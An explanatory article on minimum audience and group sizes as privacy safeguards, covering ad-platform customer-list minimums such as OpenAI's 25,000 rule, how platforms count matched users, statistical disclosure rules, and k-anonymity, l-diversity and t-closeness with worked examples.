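# Minimum audience and group sizes as a safeguard against AI targeting of individuals, and how they fail

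## What an aggregation floor is and what it is meant to prevent

ChatGPT's advertising system will not aim ads at an uploaded list of customers unless the list matches at least 25,000 ChatGPT users. This rule, which appears in OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign*, is an example of an aggregation floor, which allows an action or the release of some information only if it covers at least a set number of people. Statistical agencies use floors to decide which figures to publish, employers use them when they analyse data about their staff, and AI companies use them when they study what people do with their products. The minimums range from five people in some workplace software to OpenAI's 25,000, but they are based on much the same reasoning, that one person is hard to single out in a large enough group.

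The idea goes by several names. Viva Insights, Microsoft's workplace analytics product, has a "minimum group size" that no customer can set below five. Microsoft's *Customize Viva Insights privacy settings* also calls this a minimum aggregation threshold. Database researchers call it a minimum frequency rule. *DPSQL+* (2026), a paper on a database query tool with such a rule built in, defines it using a threshold k. The tool may release a figure about a group only if at least k distinct people contributed records to it. A customer with forty purchases has forty records but counts as one person.

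### Reaching, learning and tailoring

A floor can restrict whom someone may reach, what they may learn, or for whom they may tailor a message. Each requires a different count, and a floor on one does not restrict the other two.

OpenAI's 25,000 rule is a floor on audience size, the number of people an advertiser has made eligible to see an ad. It does not limit how many versions of the ad those people see. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026) provide for AI tools that write and rework an advertiser's ads, and that can adjust an ad on the spot to suit what a particular user is doing in OpenAI's service. An audience of 25,000 could in principle receive 25,000 different texts. The terms forbid advertisers to use these tools to reveal or hint at non-public information about a user, but this is a contractual promise separate from the audience floor.

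A minimum audience size for delivering ads also doesn't necessarily limit what an advertiser can learn about individuals. *Facebook's Advertising Platform* (Faizullabhoy and Korolova, 2018) reported that Facebook would deliver ads to an uploaded list only if it held at least 20 people, but that Audience Insights, a dashboard that described an audience's traits to advertisers, accepted a list of one. The researchers tested this on friends who had agreed to take part, and obtained accurate estimates of their income, home value and relationship status, and of their age to within a year. Facebook then extended the minimum of 20 to the dashboard and paid the researchers a $2,000 reward.

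Floors on learning count the people whose data went into a figure or description. *A scalable, aggregated genotypic–phenotypic database for human disease variation* describes a genetic database that returns an error message if fewer than five people match a query. Anthropic applies a floor when it studies how people use its Claude models. According to *Clio* (2024), its research tool, since renamed Anthropic Insights, keeps a cluster of similar conversations only if the cluster exceeds a minimum number of accounts and a minimum number of conversations. Rules like these don't restrict contact. A manager whose software shows only team averages can still send one team member an email written for that person alone.

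A floor on learning may not cover everything its operator releases. Microsoft applies the minimum group size in Viva Insights to certain charts and group comparisons. The product also produces row-level outputs, which contain metrics about individual employees without their names, but Microsoft does not list these among the outputs the minimum covers.

Floors on tailoring, which count the people who receive the same message, are rarer. The best-documented attempt comes from Google's Chrome browser. Its Protected Audience system let advertisers bid inside the browser to show an ad, using what other websites had recorded about the visitor. Google's *Partnering with Fastly* announced that Chrome would require "a crowd of 50 users per creative" (the "creative" is the ad itself) before it displayed an ad, but Google started with a threshold of ten users over 30 days and planned to raise it to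 50.

This floor, too, left reach unrestricted, because once enough people had seen an ad, an advertiser could show it to one more person of its own choosing. It also didn't fully prevent sites from learning about individuals. *Protected Audience Privacy Analysis* (Thomson, 2024), a study for the browser maker Mozilla, pointed out that websites could attach an unlimited variety of labels to their visitors. A dishonest site could then learn something about a particular visitor from the ad they clicked, even though many other people had seen the same ad. The floor covered at most 20% of traffic in the ordinary release of Chrome. In November 2025, *PSA* (Hamilton, 2024), a running thread of notices to Chrome developers, reported that Google would wind the floor down by the end of that year. Google is also removing Protected Audience itself, according to *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* (Jensen,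 2025).

### The harms in view

Designers of floors mostly want to prevent individualized targeting, which means reaching one chosen person or tailoring a message to that person. Faizullabhoy and Korolova worried first about stalking and harassment. They estimated that an attacker could show an ad to a particular victim within minutes for a few cents. An abusive former partner, for instance, would need only an old email address that still matched the victim's account, not the victim's new address or phone number.

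Manipulation is a less obvious harm. An ad written for one person's fears or habits may persuade that person better than a general one, and nobody else sees it. Thomson gives both points as reasons for Chrome's floor: a minimum might hold back the more manipulative kinds of targeting, and ads that only a handful of people see are hard for outsiders to monitor. The civil-liberties lawyer Ben Wizner raised the same worry about politics when KQED interviewed him about Facebook's political ads. He wanted a higher minimum "so that we're dealing with a more common political conversation", not a separate one for each household.

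Fraud fits the same pattern. A forged payment notice works much better if it reaches the one accountant who is expecting an invoice from the supplier it names. A floor that forces the sender to address thousands of people removes most of that advantage and makes it more likely that somebody reports the forgery.

The remaining harm is the exposure of a private fact, which can happen without anyone sending a message. Someone learns a person's salary, illness or debts from a figure meant to describe a group. Microsoft's *Configure manager settings* gives the usual reason for a floor here, which is that the smaller the group, the easier it is to guess something about an individual in it.

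### Why operators like floors

A floor is easy to state because it is a single number, which an operator can raise to make the rule stricter. When Facebook came under pressure over political advertising in 2019, one option it considered was raising the minimum audience for a political ad from 100 people to a couple of thousand, according to Fortune (2019). Facebook would not have needed a new definition of a political lie or an unfair message. Security researchers have also recommended floors. *Analysis and implementation of nanotargeting on LinkedIn based on publicly available non-PII* (2023), a paper on reaching single LinkedIn users with ads, calls a minimum audience size the most efficient way to stop the practice, though it also recommends limiting how many attributes an advertiser may combine.

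Floors are also usually easy to check, because an operator that already holds the list only has to count the distinct people on it. Chrome's floor was harder to check. A single browser had no record of how many other people had seen an ad, so Google had to run a central server to keep the tally. It then hired another company, Fastly, to relay the traffic so that the server would not receive users' IP addresses.

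The greatest attraction of a floor is probably that it requires no judgement about intent. OpenAI's terms forbid advertisers to use its audience tools to identify a user or to infer sensitive information about anyone. To enforce that clause, OpenAI has to find out what an advertiser is doing with the tools, which may be impossible from the outside. It can enforce the 25,000 rule just by counting, whoever the advertiser is. Google made websites promise publicly not to use Protected Audience to identify people across sites, but Thomson did not think the promise was a strong enough guarantee against bad behaviour, and so judged the technical protections alone.

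Governments can have other reasons to favor plain rules. Under the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), a June 2026 order, two US statistical agencies may no longer add random noise to the data. They must protect confidentiality by publishing less detail or, as a last resort, by withholding figures. The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) attributes the change to concerns that noise made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy.

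A floor binds only the operator that adopts it. During the 2016 Republican primary, Ted Cruz's campaign reportedly looked for the 60 likely caucus-goers in Iowa who would be swayed by a promise to legalize fireworks. Quartz noted that a minimum audience of a few thousand people would prevent this on Facebook, but a campaign could still reach those voters on other platforms, by mail or at their doors.

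### A toy company

Suppose a company records the department, age band (under 30, 30 to 44, 45 to 59, or 60 and over), sex and salary of each of its 200 employees. Everyone in the company can see who works where, so headcounts are known, but salaries are secret. Managers can ask the personnel system for the average salary of any group they describe, and the system applies a floor of ten, answering only if the group has at least that many members.

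| Department | Women | Men | All staff | Average salary (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 24 | 56 | 80 | 66,000 |
| Sales | 31 | 29 | 60 | 52,000 |
| Operations | 18 | 22 | 40 | 41,000 |
| Finance | 1 | 11 | 12 | 59,000 |
| Legal | 5 | 3 | 8 | withheld |
| Whole company | 79 | 121 | 200 | 56,700 |

The system withholds the average for Legal, which has eight people, but releases the average for Finance, which has twelve. The floor is meant to hide facts such as that Dana, the only woman in Finance, is in the 45 to 59 age band and earns 70,000 dollars.

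Real rules look much like this one. The German family ministry, BMFSFJ, describes a pay transparency law under which employees in workplaces with more than 200 staff can ask what colleagues of the other sex earn for the same or comparable work. They receive the median pay of at least six such colleagues and never one colleague's salary. (The toy company, with exactly 200 employees, would just escape the law.)

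Each department in the table is a cohort, a group of people that a system treats as one unit because they share a trait or a behaviour. Department, age band and sex are quasi-identifiers, attributes that don't name anybody but can single a person out in combination. Five departments, four age bands and two sexes make 40 possible combinations, so 200 employees average five per combination, half of what the floor requires. Two of the three attributes are enough to single out Dana. No list of quasi-identifiers is complete, because almost any attribute can be one if somebody holds another source of data that contains it.

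In this field, an attacker is anyone who tries to reach or learn about one chosen person through a system meant to deal only in groups. A colleague who is curious about Dana's pay counts, and no crime or particular skill is required. Thomson assumes a much more capable attacker, a set of websites that secretly pool their data, run as many browsers as they like and can get at least some visitors to click on things. A floor that is adequate against the colleague may be useless against these websites.

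Attackers also differ in their side information, meaning what they already know about the target from elsewhere. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, retells Nathan Goldschlag's example of a small county with two breweries, where a statistical agency publishes the exact number of people who work in brewing. Most readers learn only the total, but the owner of one brewery can subtract their own staff to find out how many people the competitor employs. If a total covers n people and the attacker already knows the values for m of them, n − m remain unknown, and when only one is unknown the attacker can work it out from the total. A man who sees the average salary for his twelve-person Finance department therefore has eleven unknown salaries to work out. If he and nine colleagues compared payslips, he would have two.

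The personnel system counts twelve people in Finance and releases their average. Like floors in general, this rule rests on an unstated assumption that a single count of people measures how exposed each of them is. But the count is the same for Dana, the only woman in the department, as for each of the men, although anyone who sorts the department by sex can find her at once. It also stays the same regardless of what her colleagues know or which averages the system released last week. Advertising audiences have the same problem, since a count of 25,000 matched accounts doesn't show whether their owners read ChatGPT every day or abandoned it a year ago. If the assumption is sound, the only remaining question is how high to set the floor, but if it isn't, a higher floor may add much less protection than it appears to.

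## How advertising platforms count and enforce a minimum audience

The size of a customer list depends on what is counted. The advertiser sees the number of rows in the file, but the platform can also count the accounts those rows match, the accounts still in use, the people left after filters, or the people who eventually see the ad. These totals can differ widely, and a minimum size usually applies to only one or two of them.

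A hypothetical chain of garden centres has collected 40,000 rows of customer email addresses and phone numbers over ten years and wants to advertise to those customers.

### From a customer list to a delivered ad

The advertiser or the platform first hashes the entries. A hash function turns text into a code of fixed length, and always produces the same code from the same text. According to Google's *About the customer matching process*, Google keeps hashed versions of its account holders' email addresses and phone numbers, compares them with the hashed entries in the advertiser's file, and adds an account to the list whenever two codes match. Meta's *Custom Audiences* describes much the same procedure for Facebook. Hashing can hide an address from a platform that doesn't already know it, but it doesn't stop the platform from adding an account holder to the list.

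The garden chain's 40,000 rows represent fewer than 40,000 people, because some customers gave both an email address and a phone number, and others mistyped one of them. TikTok's *How to create a Custom Audience with a customer file* nevertheless sets a minimum of 1,000 entries per file, with one entry per line. A row count is a weak safeguard by itself, since a row may not belong to anybody. TikTok also has a stricter rule, described in *About Custom Audiences*, which requires 1,000 matched users before an advertiser can use the list.

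OpenAI also counts matched users, leaving out invalid entries, duplicates and anything it can't match to an account. If 27,000 of the garden chain's customers use ChatGPT under the details in the file, the list clears the minimum of 25,000. Early users could not be sure whether the minimum applied to rows or matched users. Loomer, in *Custom Audiences Come to ChatGPT Ads*, described a note in the advertising interface that asked for at least 100,000 "identifiers", which could have meant either. If it meant matched users and only half the rows matched, an advertiser would have needed a file of 200,000 rows.

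Google counts more narrowly, requiring a list to have 100 users who have been active in the last 30 days, according to its *How your data segments work*. Google's *About Customer Match match rates* explains that ads may not reach matched users who have turned off personalized ads or haven't recently used the Google service where the ad would appear. If 19,000 of the garden chain's 27,000 matched customers were active, its list would count as 19,000. TikTok displays the total number of matched users, although its ads can reach only those who have opted in, according to its *About Customer File audiences*. Its 1,000 may therefore include people who will never see the ad.

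The advertiser can then narrow the audience with filters. The garden chain might exclude 3,000 recent buyers, which leaves 24,000 matched customers, then keep only the 600 who live near its newest shop. X's *Intro to Custom Audiences* sets a minimum of 100 X users for the list itself. Members of the list must also meet the campaign's location, age, gender and device criteria to receive the ad, so the number eligible can be much lower than the number X checked.

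Google's *Customer Match policy* forbids advertisers to combine a customer list with other criteria, such as location, if the ad would then target "a relatively small number of users". Google does not say how small, so an advertiser can't tell in advance whether 600 people near one shop are enough. Google therefore has to judge each case, which a numerical minimum was supposed to make unnecessary.

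The number of people who see the ad is usually lower still. The garden chain's budget may run out, other advertisers may outbid it, or customers may not open the app that week. If 250 of the 600 see the ad, none of the minimums for uploaded lists described here is checked against that 250. OpenAI expressly declines to guarantee an audience's size, its reach or the delivery of ads to it. Chrome's now-abandoned minimum was unusual because it was based on the number of people who had been shown the ad.

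Finally, most platforms blur the numbers they report to advertisers. Meta's *Custom Audience*, a reference page for developers, describes audience sizes as a lower and an upper bound. In its example, an audience of about 5,000 appears as 4,900 to 5,100. Google groups match rates into ranges and shows none unless at least 100 rows match different users. If totals were exact, an advertiser could add one address and see whether the total changed. This attack is discussed below, under differencing.

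### Current minimums

Meta's developer page has a status code for an audience that is too small to use, but it doesn't give the minimum. *What is the minimum audience upload limit?* (2026), a help page from the advertising software company Metadata, gives minimums of 100 for Facebook and 300 for LinkedIn. Those two figures are less certain than the others in the table, which come from the platforms themselves.

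| Platform | Minimum for targeting a list | What the platform counts | Date of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | 25,000 | Matched users, with a second check after exclusions | November 2026 |
| TikTok | 1,000 | Matched users | November 2025 |
| LinkedIn, according to Metadata | 300 | Not specified | March 2026 |
| Facebook, according to Metadata | 100 | Not specified | March 2026 |
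| Google | 100 | Users active in the last 30 days | December 2025 |
| X | 100 | Matched X users | Undated |

These minimums apply to lists that the advertiser supplies. An advertiser may be able to describe an audience by job, place or interests instead, and can sometimes narrow it to one person that way, as the section on reaching one person through a permitted audience explains.

### OpenAI's rules

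OpenAI lets advertisers use a list to limit a campaign to the people on it, exclude those people from a campaign, or bid more or less to reach them. The 25,000 minimum applies to limiting a campaign and adjusting bids, and OpenAI recommends at least 100,000 matched users for both.

When an advertiser combines inclusion and exclusion in one campaign, OpenAI requires the remaining audience to have at least 25,000 matched users. Without this second check, an advertiser could include a list of 30,000 people, exclude another list containing 29,999 of them, and be left with one person, even though each list is large enough on its own. The check also blocks the garden chain's campaign, because excluding 3,000 recent buyers reduces its audience from 27,000 to 24,000.

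OpenAI describes this second check only for exclusions. Its advertising system can also restrict a campaign to a US state, a media market or a ZIP code, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI blocks ChatGPT ad audiences under 25,000 matched users*. OpenAI doesn't explain on its help page whether the system counts the audience again after such a restriction. If it doesn't, the 25,000 minimum applies to the list, not to the number of people a local campaign can reach.

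A minimum is just as necessary for bids, though less obviously so, because advertisers could otherwise use them to single out one person. ChatGPT's advertisers compete in auctions, and a bid multiplier of 0.1 to 10 lowers or raises an advertiser's maximum bid when the viewer is on a chosen list. Officially, the multiplier doesn't affect who is eligible to see the ad. But suppose an advertiser bids 40 cents where its rivals bid two dollars, so its ad hardly ever appears. If it could apply a multiplier of ten to a list with one name on it, it would bid up to four dollars for that person, who might then be almost the only one to see the ad, even though millions were eligible. OpenAI prevents this by requiring a list to have at least 25,000 matched users before an advertiser can apply a multiplier to it.

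OpenAI has already relaxed the rule for exclusions. In July 2026, it marked every list with fewer than 25,000 matched users "Too small", and advertisers couldn't use those lists for anything. By November it marked them as ready for use, with a note restricting them to exclusions. PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* (2026) dates the change to an email OpenAI sent advertisers in the week of August 31, about seven weeks after OpenAI's help page set out the original rule. Under that rule, a shop with a few thousand recent customers couldn't avoid paying to show them ads for a product they had just bought.

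PPC Land argued that the exception fits the purpose of the floor, because a short inclusion list concentrates ads on a few identifiable people and a short exclusion list doesn't. This is right about unwanted contact, but an advertiser can also act on an individual by excluding them. Dishonest advertisers might want to hide an ad from a journalist investigating them, or from a competitor whose product they copied. OpenAI gives no lower limit for exclusion lists, so the floor no longer seems to prevent this. Short exclusion lists also make differencing easier, because they help an advertiser create two audiences that differ by one person.

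In July, OpenAI didn't let advertisers edit a list after they created it, so one count was enough to show whether the list met the minimum. Advertisers can now add, remove or replace members while a campaign is using the list. A list with 26,000 matched users on Monday might have 200 on Tuesday, so OpenAI can enforce the minimum only if it counts again after each edit.

OpenAI's contractual terms also require advertisers to have collected the data in their lists themselves, and forbid them to buy it from data brokers or circumvent the protections built into the audience tools. These terms rule out one form of padding, in which an advertiser fills out a short list with thousands of purchased addresses. A purchased address that matches an account counts toward the minimum just as a real customer's does. X, by contrast, accepts lists from third parties. If an advertiser's lists are too small,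 X advises merging two of them and uploading the result.

### Google's reduction from 1,000 to 100

Google used to require an audience of at least 1,000 people for ads on its search pages and on YouTube. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Lowers Customer Lists To 100 Visitors For Targeting* (2025) found that Google had changed its help page between June and November 2024 to allow customer lists with 100 active users to be used for search ads. The change attracted little attention until May 2025, and even then Google's advertising interface still seemed to require 1,000.

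In December 2025 Google extended the lower minimum to other lists on Search and YouTube, including lists of people who have visited an advertiser's website. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Drops Active Visitors To 100 For Search Network & YouTube* (2025) reproduces the old and new wording. Google's Display Network, which places ads on other companies' websites, already had a minimum of 100. Adegbola's *Google lowers audience size limits across Ads* reports that Google simultaneously cut the threshold for its Audience Insights reports, which limits what advertisers can learn about a group, from 1,000 to 100.

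Google still requires 1,000 matched users for customer lists that advertisers uploaded before February 2024 and have not refreshed since. Newer lists need 100 active users. The effective reduction is somewhat less than tenfold, because a list may need several hundred matched users to include 100 active ones.

Google's help pages don't give a reason for the change, but advertisers and journalists have offered plausible ones. The trade press mostly explained it as help for small businesses. MediaPost's *How Google Lowering Ad Audience Size Limits Can Improve Performance* described the aim as making this kind of advertising more accessible to smaller companies. Navah Hopkins, the marketing specialist who drew attention to the first reduction, told her followers that a brand had previously needed 1,000 people who had agreed to share their email addresses for marketing, and that the new minimum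 put Google on par with Meta.

Google's lower minimum helps small businesses less than it appears to, at least for customer lists. Google's policy lets an advertiser aim ads at an uploaded list only if it has used Google Ads for 90 days and spent more than $50,000 there in total. Other advertisers in good standing can use lists only to exclude customers from ads or observe how they respond. A florist with 150 customers and a small budget still can't aim ads at a list of them, though it can benefit from the lower minimum for visitors to its website.

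The spending rule may protect individuals better than the minimum of 100 does. A stalker would probably give up if they first had to spend $50,000, rather than the few cents that Faizullabhoy and Korolova estimated for Facebook, but might persist if they had to find another 99 active accounts. The rule does not protect against an established advertiser, or an employee with access to its account.

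### A 250-fold spread

OpenAI's minimum of 25,000 matched users is 250 times as high as the minimum of 100 at Google and X. Google leaves out inactive users, while OpenAI's page doesn't mention activity, but this difference can explain only a small part of the gap. To explain all of it, 99.6% of the matched users on a customer list would have to be inactive.

The platforms presumably didn't calculate how large a group must be to protect one person in it, because their minimums differ widely even though harassment, manipulation and fraud are possible on all of them. X says its minimum reflects respect for users' privacy, but doesn't explain why this requires 100 people rather than 50 or 1,000. OpenAI doesn't explain its minimum of 25,000 or, as PPC Land pointed out, its recommendation of 100,000. A service where people talk at length about their lives may have good reason to set a higher minimum,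 but OpenAI's help page doesn't give a reason.

The changes over time are also hard to connect with a calculation of risk. Facebook's minimum for an uploaded list was 20 in 2018, and *Why am I getting an error message* (Sigler, 2021), a post on the support forum of the email-marketing company Klaviyo, still gave that number. A Klaviyo employee updated it to 100 in 2023. Google lowered its minimum from 1,000 to 100. The two largest companies in the table thus reached the same number, one by raising its minimum and the other by lowering it, which looks more like convergence on a convention than two separate risk assessments. However, the evidence for Facebook is secondhand, and neither company has explained its reasoning on these pages.

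Demand from small advertisers doesn't explain the spread by itself either. OpenAI's *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads* describes small and medium-sized businesses as a material share of its advertising business. Yet OpenAI has kept a minimum that prevents most of them from using list targeting, and has relaxed it only for exclusions.

The platforms' minimums are therefore poor evidence of what is safe. Anyone who used one in a new rule would also have to use the platform's method of counting. For example, a minimum of 1,000 would allow the garden chain's local campaign if applied to the 27,000 matched customers, but would block it if applied to the 600 who live near the new shop.

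## Minimum group sizes in published statistics and records

Statistical agencies use much smaller minimums than advertising platforms do, and they explain how they set them. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (second edition, 2025), produced in a project involving statistical institutes from eight European countries, bases the usual minimum of three on the subtraction in the example of the two breweries. When a total covers three companies, none of them can work out another's exact figure on its own.

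Under this threshold rule, an agency publishes a cell (one entry in a table) only if a minimum number of respondents contributed to it. A higher minimum protects against respondents who pool their figures. For example, a minimum of five is enough if up to three collude. But the handbook's chapter on business totals, sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, doubts that a minimum above three normally makes sense, because an agency rarely knows how many figures an attacker already has. If 99 of the 100 companies in a cell are publicly listed and publish their turnover, the agency would need a minimum of 101 to protect the remaining company's figure.

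Many agencies set higher minimums anyway. CMS, which runs the US health insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid, forbids researchers to display any cell with a count below 11, according to its *Manuscripts & Publications*. ResDAC's *CMS Cell Size Suppression Policy* (2024) applies this rule to counts from 1 to 10 and allows zeros. CMS requires a sample of at least 50 for medians, percentiles, minimums and maximums, presumably because such a figure can be one patient's actual value.

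In Britain, a 1947 law on business surveys forbids the government to reveal how many returns a figure is based on if there were fewer than five. The Government Analysis Function's *Statistical Disclosure Control for tables produced from surveys* (2026) says three respondents are enough for most household surveys, on the assumption that a respondent can recognise at most one other.

*10 is the safest number that there's ever been* (2022), a paper on choosing thresholds, found that raising the minimum group size can increase the risk of disclosure as well as reduce it. Clearer guidance on what researchers may release sometimes reduced the risk more than a higher minimum did.

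### Suppression and coarsening

An agency can deal with a small cell by suppression (withholding the figure) or coarsening (publishing less detail). ResDAC gives the example of 2,690 patients who had a certain procedure, of whom 94 were aged 80 to 84 and six were 85 or over. A researcher can coarsen the table by merging these two groups into a single group of 100 patients aged 80 or over. If the researcher instead suppressed only the six, a reader could work it out by subtracting the other age groups from the total, so the researcher has to suppress a second figure too (the section on differencing returns to this).

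According to PRB's *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*, rounding and merging small areas into larger ones are also forms of coarsening, which the June 2026 order on US statistics favors over other methods. Both coarsening and suppression remove information. In ResDAC's example, readers can no longer see how rare the procedure is among the very old. The Government Analysis Function advises statisticians to consider withholding a table if they would have to suppress more than 60% of it.

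### When one firm makes up most of a total

The threshold rule counts contributors but ignores their size, so it suits business statistics poorly. Suppose ten firms in a region have a combined turnover of 100 million dollars. The largest firm accounts for 95 million, the second largest for 2 million, and the other eight for 3 million together. The cell passes a minimum of three, five or ten. But anyone who knows that one firm dominates the region can use the published total as an estimate of that firm's turnover and be only about 5% too high. The second-largest firm can subtract its own 2 million and get within about 3%.

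Adding small firms to the cell wouldn't protect the dominant one. sdcTools describes a cell of 51 mining companies in which one has 99% of the turnover, so the total reveals that company's turnover more precisely than it would in the cell of ten.

Agencies therefore add rules about concentration. Let X be the cell's total and x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on the contributions, from largest to smallest. Under the dominance rule, or (n,k) rule, a cell is unsafe if its n largest contributors account for more than k% of the total:

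x₁ + … + xₙ > (k/100) × X

Under the p-percent rule, a cell is unsafe if everything except the two largest contributions adds up to less than p% of the largest:

X − x₁ − x₂ < (p/100) × x₁

The second formula limits how closely the second-largest firm can estimate x₁. That firm knows x₂, so its best estimate of x₁ is X − x₂, and the rule requires this estimate to be at least p% too high. In the example, with p set to 10, the eight small firms would need a combined turnover of at least 9.5 million to hide the largest firm's turnover. Their combined turnover is 3 million, so the agency withholds the total. A dominance rule with n = 1 and k = 75 would also withhold it, because the largest firm's 95 million is more than 75% of the total.

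The two rules can give different results. sdcTools gives the example of a total of 100,000 to which the two largest firms contribute 50,000 and 49,000. A (1,90) dominance rule allows publication, since no firm has more than 90%, but the second firm can estimate the first one's figure as 51,000, only 2% too high. A (2,90) rule would withhold this total, but it can also withhold harmless cells. If the two largest firms have 48% and 45% of a total, the cell fails the (2,90) rule, even though the second firm's estimate of the first would be almost 15% too high. sdcTools recommends the p-percent rule for this reason.

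The rules also apply to people's earnings. The Government Analysis Function gives the example of five people who earn £1,000, £70, £60, £50 and £40 a week, an average of £244. The person on £70 can multiply the average by five, subtract their own £70 and estimate the top salary at £1,150, which is 15% too high. The cell is unsafe if p is 20 but safe if p is 10. Agencies typically set p between 5 and 25, depending on how sensitive the data are.

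Agencies also keep the value of p secret, because a firm that knew it could estimate a competitor's turnover more closely. Suppose the second-largest firm subtracts its own turnover from a published total and gets 110 million. If it knows that p is 10, it can infer that the largest firm's turnover is at most 100 million, because otherwise the agency would have withheld the total. Because p is secret, outsiders can't check whether an agency has applied the rule correctly, as they could with a published minimum.

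### k-anonymity

Researchers often need individual records rather than totals. In the 1990s, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that removing names is not enough to make such records anonymous. A Massachusetts agency had released medical data on about 135,000 state employees and their families, without names but with ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for $20 and looked up the state's governor, William Weld. Six people on the list shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of those three who lived in his ZIP code.

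Sweeney and Pierangela Samarati responded in 1998 with k-anonymity. In *k-anonymity*, Sweeney (2002) defines a table as k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears at least k times. Anyone searching by those attributes therefore cannot distinguish a record from at least k − 1 others.

Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, in *ℓ-Diversity*, illustrate this with twelve invented hospital patients. The hospital wants to publish their diagnoses in a 4-anonymous table. (It also blanks out a column for nationality, omitted here.)

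| Patient | ZIP code | Age | Published ZIP code | Published age | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13053 | 28 | 130** | Under 30 | Heart disease |
| 2 | 13068 | 29 | 130** | Under 30 | Heart disease |
| 3 | 13068 | 21 | 130** | Under 30 | Viral infection |
| 4 | 13053 | 23 | 130** | Under 30 | Viral infection |
| 5 | 14853 | 50 | 1485* | 40 or over | Cancer |
| 6 | 14853 | 55 | 1485* | 40 or over | Heart disease |
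| 7 | 14850 | 47 | 1485* | 40 or over | Viral infection |
| 8 | 14850 | 49 | 1485* | 40 or over | Viral infection |
| 9 | 13053 | 31 | 130** | 30 to 39 | Cancer |
| 10 | 13053 | 37 | 130** | 30 to 39 | Cancer |
| 11 | 13068 | 36 | 130** | 30 to 39 | Cancer |
| 12 | 13068 | 35 | 130** | 30 to 39 | Cancer |

Patients 1 to 4 live in ZIP codes 13053 and 13068, which share only their first three digits, so the hospital publishes 130** for all four. It replaces their ages, which range from 21 to 29, with "under 30". Patients 5 to 8 live in 14853 and 14850, so the hospital can keep four digits and publish 1485*, and it replaces their ages with "40 or over". Patients 9 to 12 live in the same two ZIP codes as the first four and also get 130**, but they are in their thirties, so they form a separate group. Every published combination of ZIP code and age appears exactly four times.

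Suppose a neighbour sees an ambulance take Bob to this hospital. The neighbour knows that Bob is 31 and lives in 13053, so his record must be one of the last four. All four patients have cancer, so the neighbour learns that Bob has cancer without knowing which record is his. This requires no computation or second dataset, even though the table is 4-anonymous.

Sweeney's example of a 2-anonymous table has the same flaw. Two of its records describe black women born in 1965, and both women have hypertension.

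Machanavajjhala and colleagues estimated how often this would happen by chance. If three diagnoses are equally common and unrelated to age or ZIP code, all five members of a group will have the same diagnosis in 1 of every 81 groups. With 60,000 records in groups of five, this would expose about 740 people. By the same reasoning, all the members of a group of 50 should almost never share a diagnosis.

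In real data, nearly all the members of a large group can share the same secret. The researchers took 45,222 US census records, treated each person's salary class as the secret, and produced k-anonymous tables that were no coarser than necessary. With a minimum group size of 50 (k = 50), all five tables still contained groups in which at least 95% of people were in the same salary class. These groups held an average of about 8,000 records per table, or 18% of the data. People of similar age and education tend to have similar incomes, so grouping them by age and education also tends to group them by income.

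However, the salary variable had only two classes, which makes such groups much more likely. The researchers repeated the test on 4.6 million retail records, where the secret was the cost of a purchase and had 147 possible values. Fewer than 0.1% of those records were in such groups.

### ℓ-diversity and t-closeness

Machanavajjhala and colleagues proposed ℓ-diversity as a remedy. It requires every group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive attribute. In the simplest version, this means ℓ different values, but one value could still account for nearly the whole group. A stricter version uses entropy, a measure of how evenly the values are spread. If p_s is the share of the group with value s, the group must satisfy

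−Σ p_s log p_s ≥ log ℓ

The hospital can fix its table by keeping four digits of every ZIP code and using only two age bands, up to 40 and over 40. Bob then shares a group with patients 1, 4 and 10. Of the four, one has heart disease, one has a viral infection, and two, including Bob, have cancer, so the neighbour can no longer be sure of Bob's diagnosis. The group has three different diagnoses but scores only 2.8 on the entropy measure because the diagnoses are not equally common.

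ℓ-diversity also offers some protection against side information. An attacker has to rule out ℓ − 1 values to be certain of the remaining one. In the 4-anonymous table, someone who knew that patient 3 was very unlikely to have heart disease could conclude that she had a viral infection. In the new table, cancer is still possible.

*t-Closeness* (Li, Li and Venkatasubramanian, 2007) showed that diverse groups can still reveal a lot about their members. Suppose 1% of people in a table have tested positive for a virus, but half the members of one group have. No group can be more diverse when there are only two possible results, yet anyone who knows that a person is in this group will raise their estimate of the chance that the person tested positive from 1% to 50%. In another example, one member of a group of three has a gastric ulcer, one has gastritis and one has stomach cancer. The diagnoses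 differ, but everyone in the group has a stomach disease.

Under their alternative, t-closeness, the distribution of the sensitive attribute within each group must be no further than a limit t from its distribution in the whole table. The researchers measure this distance as the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, so moving someone from a salary of 3,000 to 4,000 counts for less than moving them from 3,000 to 11,000.

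For instance, take nine people with salaries of 3,000, 4,000 and so on up to 11,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distribution of salaries in a group earning 3,000, 4,000 and 5,000 is at a distance of 0.375 from that of all nine people. For a group earning 6,000, 8,000 and 11,000, the distance is 0.167. If t is 0.2, the second group is acceptable but the first is not, because it would reveal that its members are badly paid.

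t-closeness does not limit what the table as a whole reveals. If 90% of a clinic's patients have HIV, every group can match the table perfectly, and a neighbour who knows that someone attended the clinic will still be 90% sure of the diagnosis. Li and colleagues accept this, arguing that anyone who publishes a table intends to reveal its overall distribution.

A strict limit also makes the data less useful. At t = 0, every age group must have the same mix of diseases as the whole table, so a researcher could not discover that a disease mostly affects older people. k-anonymity, ℓ-diversity and t-closeness each test only a single table, but several overlapping tables can together reveal what each one hides (see the section on composition).

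### Hiding who someone is and hiding what is true of them

Li and colleagues distinguish between identity disclosure, which links a person to a particular record, and attribute disclosure, which reveals something new about a person. Bob's case involved attribute disclosure without identity disclosure. k-anonymity limited his neighbour's chance of picking out his record to one in four, but the neighbour still learned his diagnosis because all four records contained the same one.

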